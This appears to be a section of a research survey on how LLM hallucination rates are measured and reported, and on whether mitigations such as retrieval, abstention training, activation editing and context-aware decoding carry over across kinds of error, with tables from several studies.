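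In v1.1, Artificial Analysis removed questions from v1 that had become too easy, and it warns that most models' scores fell as a result. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on v1.1, while Fable 5.1 scored 43 on v1. Because the test became harder, Fable 5.2 is probably an improvement on Fable 5.1. But the 24-point difference doesn't measure the size of the improvement, which would require testing both models on the same version.

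Comparing model rankings across benchmarks is safer than comparing hallucination rates only if the differences between the benchmarks affect all models in about the same way. Harder questions often affect models similarly, but changing the information available to the models often affects some more than others. Models ranked differently even across HalluWorld's three settings, which come from one team.

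Small differences between rates may also be due to sampling error. Fable 5.2's accuracy is based on 3,000 questions, so its margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. Its hallucination rate is based on only the roughly 630 questions it didn't answer correctly, so the margin is about 4 points. As models answer more questions correctly, the hallucination rate is based on fewer questions and its margin of error grows.

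### A reporting template

Most of these problems would be easier to handle if every published rate came with its counts and a short description of the test. The date and version matter more than they may seem. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on its overall index on September 1, 2026, and 53 eight days later. The two announcements refer to different component tests, so the index had evidently changed while the model stayed the same.

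Developers revise their figures too. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's benchmark results after announcing the model on September 3. Some of the changes raised Astra's scores and lowered those of Anthropic's models. A comparison based on the first version would therefore differ from one made a day later.

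The template below uses AA-Omniscience v1.1 as its example. A longer version would add the judge's name and prompt.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark, version and date | AA-Omniscience v1.1, released October 2026; results from early December 2026 |
| Model and settings | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort, default fallback to another model enabled |
| Reference world (W) | An answer key based on academic and industry sources |
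| View (V) | The question only, without tools |
| Conflict policy (P) | The answer key decides; the prompt contains no competing source |
| Unit and labels | One label per answer: correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted |
| Sample | 3,000 questions, one run |
| Results per 100 questions | 79 correct, about 12 incorrect, about 9 partial or not attempted |
| Hallucination rate and denominator | About 57% of questions not answered correctly (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures) |
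| Same result with other denominators | About 12% of all questions; about 13% of answers that were fully right or wrong |

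## Does a method that reduces one kind of hallucination reduce the others?

Developers often use a single percentage to sum up how well a method reduces hallucination. Liu and colleagues ask what the figure would measure in a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%", and whether the improvement would carry over to other tasks.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports a 39.3% reduction in the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on long answers about people and other entities. GPT-4.1 splits each answer into atomic claims, and a smaller model checks whether retrieved text supports them. The rate is the share of claims that fail this check, so a claim the text never mentions counts as an error. The reduction is relative, so about 61% of the original error rate remains. No benchmark in the study supplies a document that contradicts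 what the model learned, so we can't predict from this result how the model would treat one.

The same outputs can count as a reduction in hallucination under one conflict policy and an increase under another. NQ-Swap is a set of questions whose supporting passages have a wrong name planted in place of the right one. Context-aware decoding (CAD) compares a model's predictions with and without the passage and amplifies the difference, which pushes the model toward the passage. *DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that CAD raised the share of Llama 3 70B's answers that gave the planted name from 76.1% to 84.7%. If the benchmark treats the passage as correct, the error rate fell from 23.9% to 15.3%, a relative reduction of 36%. If it treats real-world facts as correct, nearly all the answers with the planted name are wrong, and the error rate rose from about 76% to about 85%.

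### What each kind of method changes

Liu and colleagues sort mitigations by which part of their definition each targets. Better retrieval changes the view, V. Verifiers, abstention training and calibration change how a system judges or expresses truth, which they connect to the truth function, T, or to the model's incentives. Further training can bring the model's internal picture closer to the reference world, W. Methods like context-aware decoding, which change which source a model follows, correspond to the conflict policy, P, though Liu and colleagues don't list them.

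The matching is less exact than it sounds, because the grader sets W, P and T. Further training changes what the model has learned about W, but not W itself. A verifier attached to a chatbot changes which claims reach the user and leaves the benchmark's labels the same.

| Method | What changes | Errors it can prevent | Errors it may leave or add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | What the model sees (V) | Missing or outdated facts | Misreadings, and new conflicts between documents and memory |
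| Abstention training | When the model answers | Guesses | Confident false beliefs, and refusals of questions it could answer |
| Verification | Which claims pass a check (the system's stand-in for T) | Claims that the checker's source contradicts | Mistakes by the checker or in its source |
| Further training on facts | What the model knows (its approximation of W) | Errors about the facts it trained on | Misreadings, and errors about other facts |
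| Prompts or decoding that favor one source | Which source the model follows (its stand-in for P) | Answers from the wrong source | Errors whenever the other source should win |

This explains why retrieval helps a lot with factual questions but, according to Liu and colleagues, barely helps with running code or navigating websites. In those tasks, the reference world is the state of a program or a page, which no stored document describes.

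In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval and abstention training separately and together. They trained small models by reinforcement learning, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A comparison version also got −1 for "I don't know". The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four question-answering benchmarks, with declined answers calculated as the remainder.

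| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Retrieval only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Training that penalizes "I don't know" | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Training that doesn't penalize it | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| The same training, plus retrieval | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With retrieval, the model gave more correct answers but declined less often, so wrong answers rose slightly. For Qwen2.5 7B, however, retrieval cut wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%. Abstention training cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half without adding any correct ones. Its refusals were clearly selective, since declining the same number of questions at random would have lowered its correct answers to about 19%.

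That selectivity is some evidence against the conjecture in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that improving models' awareness of what they don't know may be fundamentally difficult. The paper argues that most gains on factual questions have come from expanding what models know rather than from improving this awareness. On these four benchmarks, at least, training improved it considerably.

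The method behind the 39.3% figure trains a model using a verifier that compares each answer with web pages and gives a reward only if it finds no contradiction. The trained model answers without documents. On short questions, it mostly learned to decline, and wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities, and by 21.7% on the science test GPQA. In long answers, it made nearly as many correct claims as before but far fewer false ones. Chen and colleagues also report a drop of only 1.4% on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, compared with 22.8% for a version that earned partial credit for its share of supported claims.

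### Better factuality, worse use of context

Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran an early direct test of whether improvements carry over in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*. They tested Llama 2 with several methods that aim to make a model state what it already knows more reliably, without retraining it. TruthX and inference-time intervention (ITI) edit the model's internal activations. DoLa compares the predictions of the model's later and earlier layers, and ICD compares the model's predictions with those of a version induced to hallucinate.

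They measured factuality with TruthfulQA and FActScore, and use of context with MQuAKE. MQuAKE's questions require the model to accept counterfactual statements. One question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the creator of *WWE Velocity*, a wrestling show, is a citizen. The prompt states that Stan Lee created the show and that the official language of the US is German, so the expected answer is "German". The last column below gives accuracy when the prompt also contained ten worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

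| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FActScore | Counterfactual context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.6% | 54.6% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| TruthX | 54.2% | 73.9% | 65.3% | 26.5% |
| ICD | 46.3% | 69.1% | 66.3% | 60.5% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 54.7% | 62.4% | 65.7% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 60.8% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

TruthX improved TruthfulQA scores the most but also harmed the use of context the most, with a fall of 56 percentage points. The paper reports this fall as 67.9, the relative decline in percent, although most other declines in the same table are in percentage points. Comparing 67.9 with the 20.0 reported for DoLa would exaggerate the difference, since DoLa's relative decline is 24%.

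On TruthfulQA, DoLa increased the share of probability that the model gives to all the true answers together (MC2), but reduced the share of questions on which it rates the best answer as the most likely (MC1). A paper could report either result as the effect on hallucination.

The gains didn't even carry over reliably from one factuality test to another. TruthX added 16.6 points on MC1 but only 1.5 on FActScore. In tests by Gema and colleagues, ITI raised Llama 3 8B's MC1 score from 39.4% to 43.7% but lowered its accuracy from 56.6% to 48.4% on TriviaQA and from 26.6% to 15.6% on PopQA. ITI learns its edits from TruthfulQA data, so it may partly be learning what that benchmark's questions look like.

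Abstention also explains some of the apparent progress. With ICD, the 13B version of Llama 2 gained 7 points on FActScore, but the share of prompts it answered fell from 77.0% to 46.9%. The model may have skipped the people it knew least about, which FActScore does not penalize.

To find out why context lost influence, Bi and colleagues examined 2,000 questions on which the context and the model's memory gave different answers. They compared the probabilities of the two answers at the first word fragment where they differ, which for "United States" and "United Kingdom" is the second word. Every method lowered the probability of the context's answer and raised that of the remembered one, and with TruthX the remembered answer was more probable on average. Only one answer can fill that position, so strengthening one tends to weaken the other. New context normally also changes the model's internal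 representation of the answer, and ITI and TruthX made that change smaller.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to have created more chances for memorized facts to interfere. The reasoning raised the unmodified model's accuracy slightly, from 81.3% to 82.5%, but lowered TruthX's from 32.7% to 26.5%. In one printed example, a modified model accepts that Stan Lee created the show but then states that the official language of the US "is not German; it is primarily English".

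That objection is reasonable outside the exercise. Here it counts as a failure because the model is supposed to follow the context, as the worked examples make clear. Still, the low score doesn't show that TruthX is good at resisting falsehoods. All the edits were counterfactual, so a model that rejects false statements and a model that ignores its context altogether would both score badly. Testing with a matching set of true statements about events after the model's training would distinguish the two.

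### Newer evidence of trade-offs

*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for trade-offs among a wider range of errors. The team wrote or collected 9,448 test items covering four kinds of error: wrong stored knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. They tested mitigations on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the hallucination rates from those tests, and its reasoning column covers only mathematics.

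| Version | Wrong knowledge | Missing knowledge | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one example in the prompt | 43.15% | 11.95% | 35.28% | 94.99% |
| Three examples in the prompt | 43.04% | 11.79% | 35.03% | 94.81% |
| Instruction-tuned version | 38.61% | 11.78% | 33.76% | 95.17% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning | 67.02% | 29.56% | 61.87% | 89.09% |

Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the rate of mathematical errors by 5.9 points but raised the other three error rates by 18 to 27 points. Giving three examples instead of one lowered all four rates, but by at most 0.25 points, so no strategy substantially improved all four.

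This is weak support for a general trade-off between kinds of hallucination. Training a small model on one narrow dataset can damage its other skills, whatever the aim of the training. *PRISM* also defines hallucination broadly, as any shortfall from a perfect score, so a reply that exceeds a word limit counts. HalluWorld found a milder contrast, in which extended thinking nearly eliminated GPT-5.5's chess errors but did not help it in the gridworld.

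In models that describe images, the usual side effect of reducing hallucination is missing detail. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested six mitigations that work while the model is answering, without retraining it, on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. One of the benchmarks, CHAIR, compares descriptions of 500 photographs with lists of the objects in them.

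| Model and method | Sentences with a nonexistent object | Named objects that don't exist | Real objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unmodified | 46.6% | 14.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with CEI | 31.0% | 9.5% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 with M3ID | 56.2% | 15.7% | 82.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, unmodified | 33.0% | 9.1% | 64.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with AFTER | 25.8% | 9.3% | 62.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT with CAAC | 30.0% | 8.7% | 64.8% |

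CEI cut LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level hallucination rate by a third, but the share of real objects that the model named also fell by 11 points. Fazli and colleagues call this "risk suppression", meaning that a model makes fewer errors because it makes fewer claims. The middle column suggests that risk suppression only partly explains CEI's result, because the objects the model did name were more often real. It better explains AFTER's result on LLaVA-NeXT, where the sentence-level rate fell by 7 points but the objects named were no more likely to be real than before.

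The paper slightly overstates its results when it concludes that no method both reduced hallucinations and provided more information. CAAC did both on LLaVA-NeXT, though barely. On AMBER, a similar benchmark, AFTER lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate by 1 point and raised its coverage of real objects by 2.7 points. CAAC lowered the same rate from 31.3% to 23.0% while reducing coverage by 0.4 points, a loss most users would accept.

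Fazli and colleagues also checked general ability with MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. No method raised the average score for more than one of the three models. But the unmodified models scored only 32% to 34%, and guessing among four options gives 25%, so scores had little room to fall even if a method damaged general ability.

Trade-offs can also occur when answers are judged only against the context. In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned. They counted memory errors, where the model ignores the passage and answers from what it learned, and misreadings, where it takes the wrong answer from the passage. They compared an ordinary model with prompts and decoding methods that favor context, on altered versions of the MuSiQue and SQuAD datasets.

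| Method | MuSiQue: memory errors | MuSiQue: misreadings | SQuAD: memory errors | SQuAD: misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompt that favors context | 9.0% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 14.1% |
| Decoding that favors context | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |

With the decoding method, the combined rate of the two kinds of error on MuSiQue rose from 18.8% to 21.6%, but a benchmark that counted only memory errors would show a 46% reduction.

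Zhang and colleagues think that suppressing a model's memory damages its comprehension. Part of the increase in misreadings has a less worrying explanation. When a model stops answering a hard question from memory, it has to read the passage, and it will sometimes misread it. A memory error then becomes a misreading, but nothing else gets worse. This could explain the prompting results on SQuAD, where memory errors fell by 7.4 points and misreadings rose by 7.0, but not the decoding results, where misreadings rose by more than memory errors fell. Prompts aren't dependable either, since forceful wording helped one small model and hurt another in *Task Matters*.

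The FaithfulRAG paper tests its own method, which has the model write down what it already knows about the question and finds the parts of the passage closest to those statements. The model drafts an answer from these parts, judges whether they are sufficient, and consults the rest of the passage if they aren't. The method reduced memory errors by 6.8 points and misreadings by 1.6. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 79.9% on the altered MuSiQue passages and from 69.5% to 86.3% on the altered SQuAD passages.

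FaithfulRAG also did slightly better than the ordinary model on unaltered passages, while most rival methods did worse than the ordinary model. One rival prompt reduced accuracy on MuSiQue from 84% to 38.3% because the model often refused to answer. But the context determines the right answer in all of these tests, so they show that one method can reduce two ways of mishandling a document, not that it makes a model more accurate when it has no document.

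### Methods that improve both

Some methods improve both faithfulness and factuality, although rarely by similar amounts. DeCoRe, by Gema and colleagues, switches off the attention heads that copy information from the context. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. The resulting version of the model hallucinates more, and DeCoRe steers the original away from the words that version tends to produce.

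*Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called DCO. It treats the model's running internal state as a summary of the context and splits each attention head's output into a part parallel to that state and a part perpendicular to it. If a head's output is unusually poorly aligned with the state compared with the other heads in its layer, DCO weakens the perpendicular part. The table compares DCO with the simpler version of DeCoRe on Llama 3. The questions in the first and third rows come from Natural Questions.

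| Test | 8B: unmodified | 8B: DeCoRe | 8B: DCO | 70B: unmodified | 70B: DeCoRe | 70B: DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a supporting document | 69.7% | 70.6% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Questions with an altered document (NQ-Swap) | 60.6% | 64.4% | 63.0% | 76.1% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
| Questions without a document | 29.0% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 40.1% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.4% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 51.3% | 48.2% |

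DCO raised all four scores on the 8B model, which makes it the clearest counterexample to a general trade-off. On the 70B model, it raised scores a lot with a supporting document and less without one, but lowered them by about a point on each of the other two tests. DeCoRe mainly improved the use of altered documents and left recall without a document almost unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues obtained the DCO results by using different settings for different tasks, with a tighter constraint where the model had to accept counterfactual evidence. In effect, they set the conflict policy by hand before each test. A developer can do the same for a product that always trusts its documents, but a general chatbot would need some way to choose the setting for each question.

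Other results are partial counterexamples. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained a model to build its answers from copied fragments of the context. The model beat earlier methods with both original and counterfactual passages, but both tests reward agreement with the passage. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes training that favors factual answers over merely well-liked ones. Hallucinations fell, and helpfulness held steady or improved on six of seven models. The seventh, Qwen3-8B, had the largest reduction in hallucinations but became slightly less helpful.

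### The minimum test for a general claim

Anyone who claims that a method reduces hallucination in general should test it against at least two references, using the same settings: real-world facts for questions without a document, and a supplied text for questions with one. At least one more test should use a text that contradicts the facts and include an instruction about which to follow. It would be better to run this test with each instruction, because a method like context-aware decoding can pass when the instruction favors the text just by following every text.

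The results should give correct, wrong and declined answers separately, along with a measure of how much correct information the answers contain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* similarly recommends measuring how much each mitigation reduces usefulness. Kim and colleagues' re-evaluation of 14 methods adds a reason to break the errors down further, since a method may mainly fix answers that rephrasing the question would have fixed anyway.

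| Study | World facts | Supplied text | Conflict | Abstention | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | Yes | Only in conflict | Yes | Yes | Number of facts per answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues (TruthRL) | Yes | Supplied, but the answer key decides | No | Yes | Correct answers only |
| Zhang and colleagues (FaithfulRAG) | No | Yes | Yes | Mentioned for some methods | No |
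| Zhao and colleagues (DCO) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gema and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | On TruthfulQA | On TruthfulQA |

Gema and colleagues come closest to the full test. On Llama 3 8B, the simpler version of DeCoRe raised agreement with altered documents by 3.8 points and accuracy without documents by 0.4 points. When the model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers barely changed, while the share of questions it declined fell by 2 points and the share of informative answers rose by 4.
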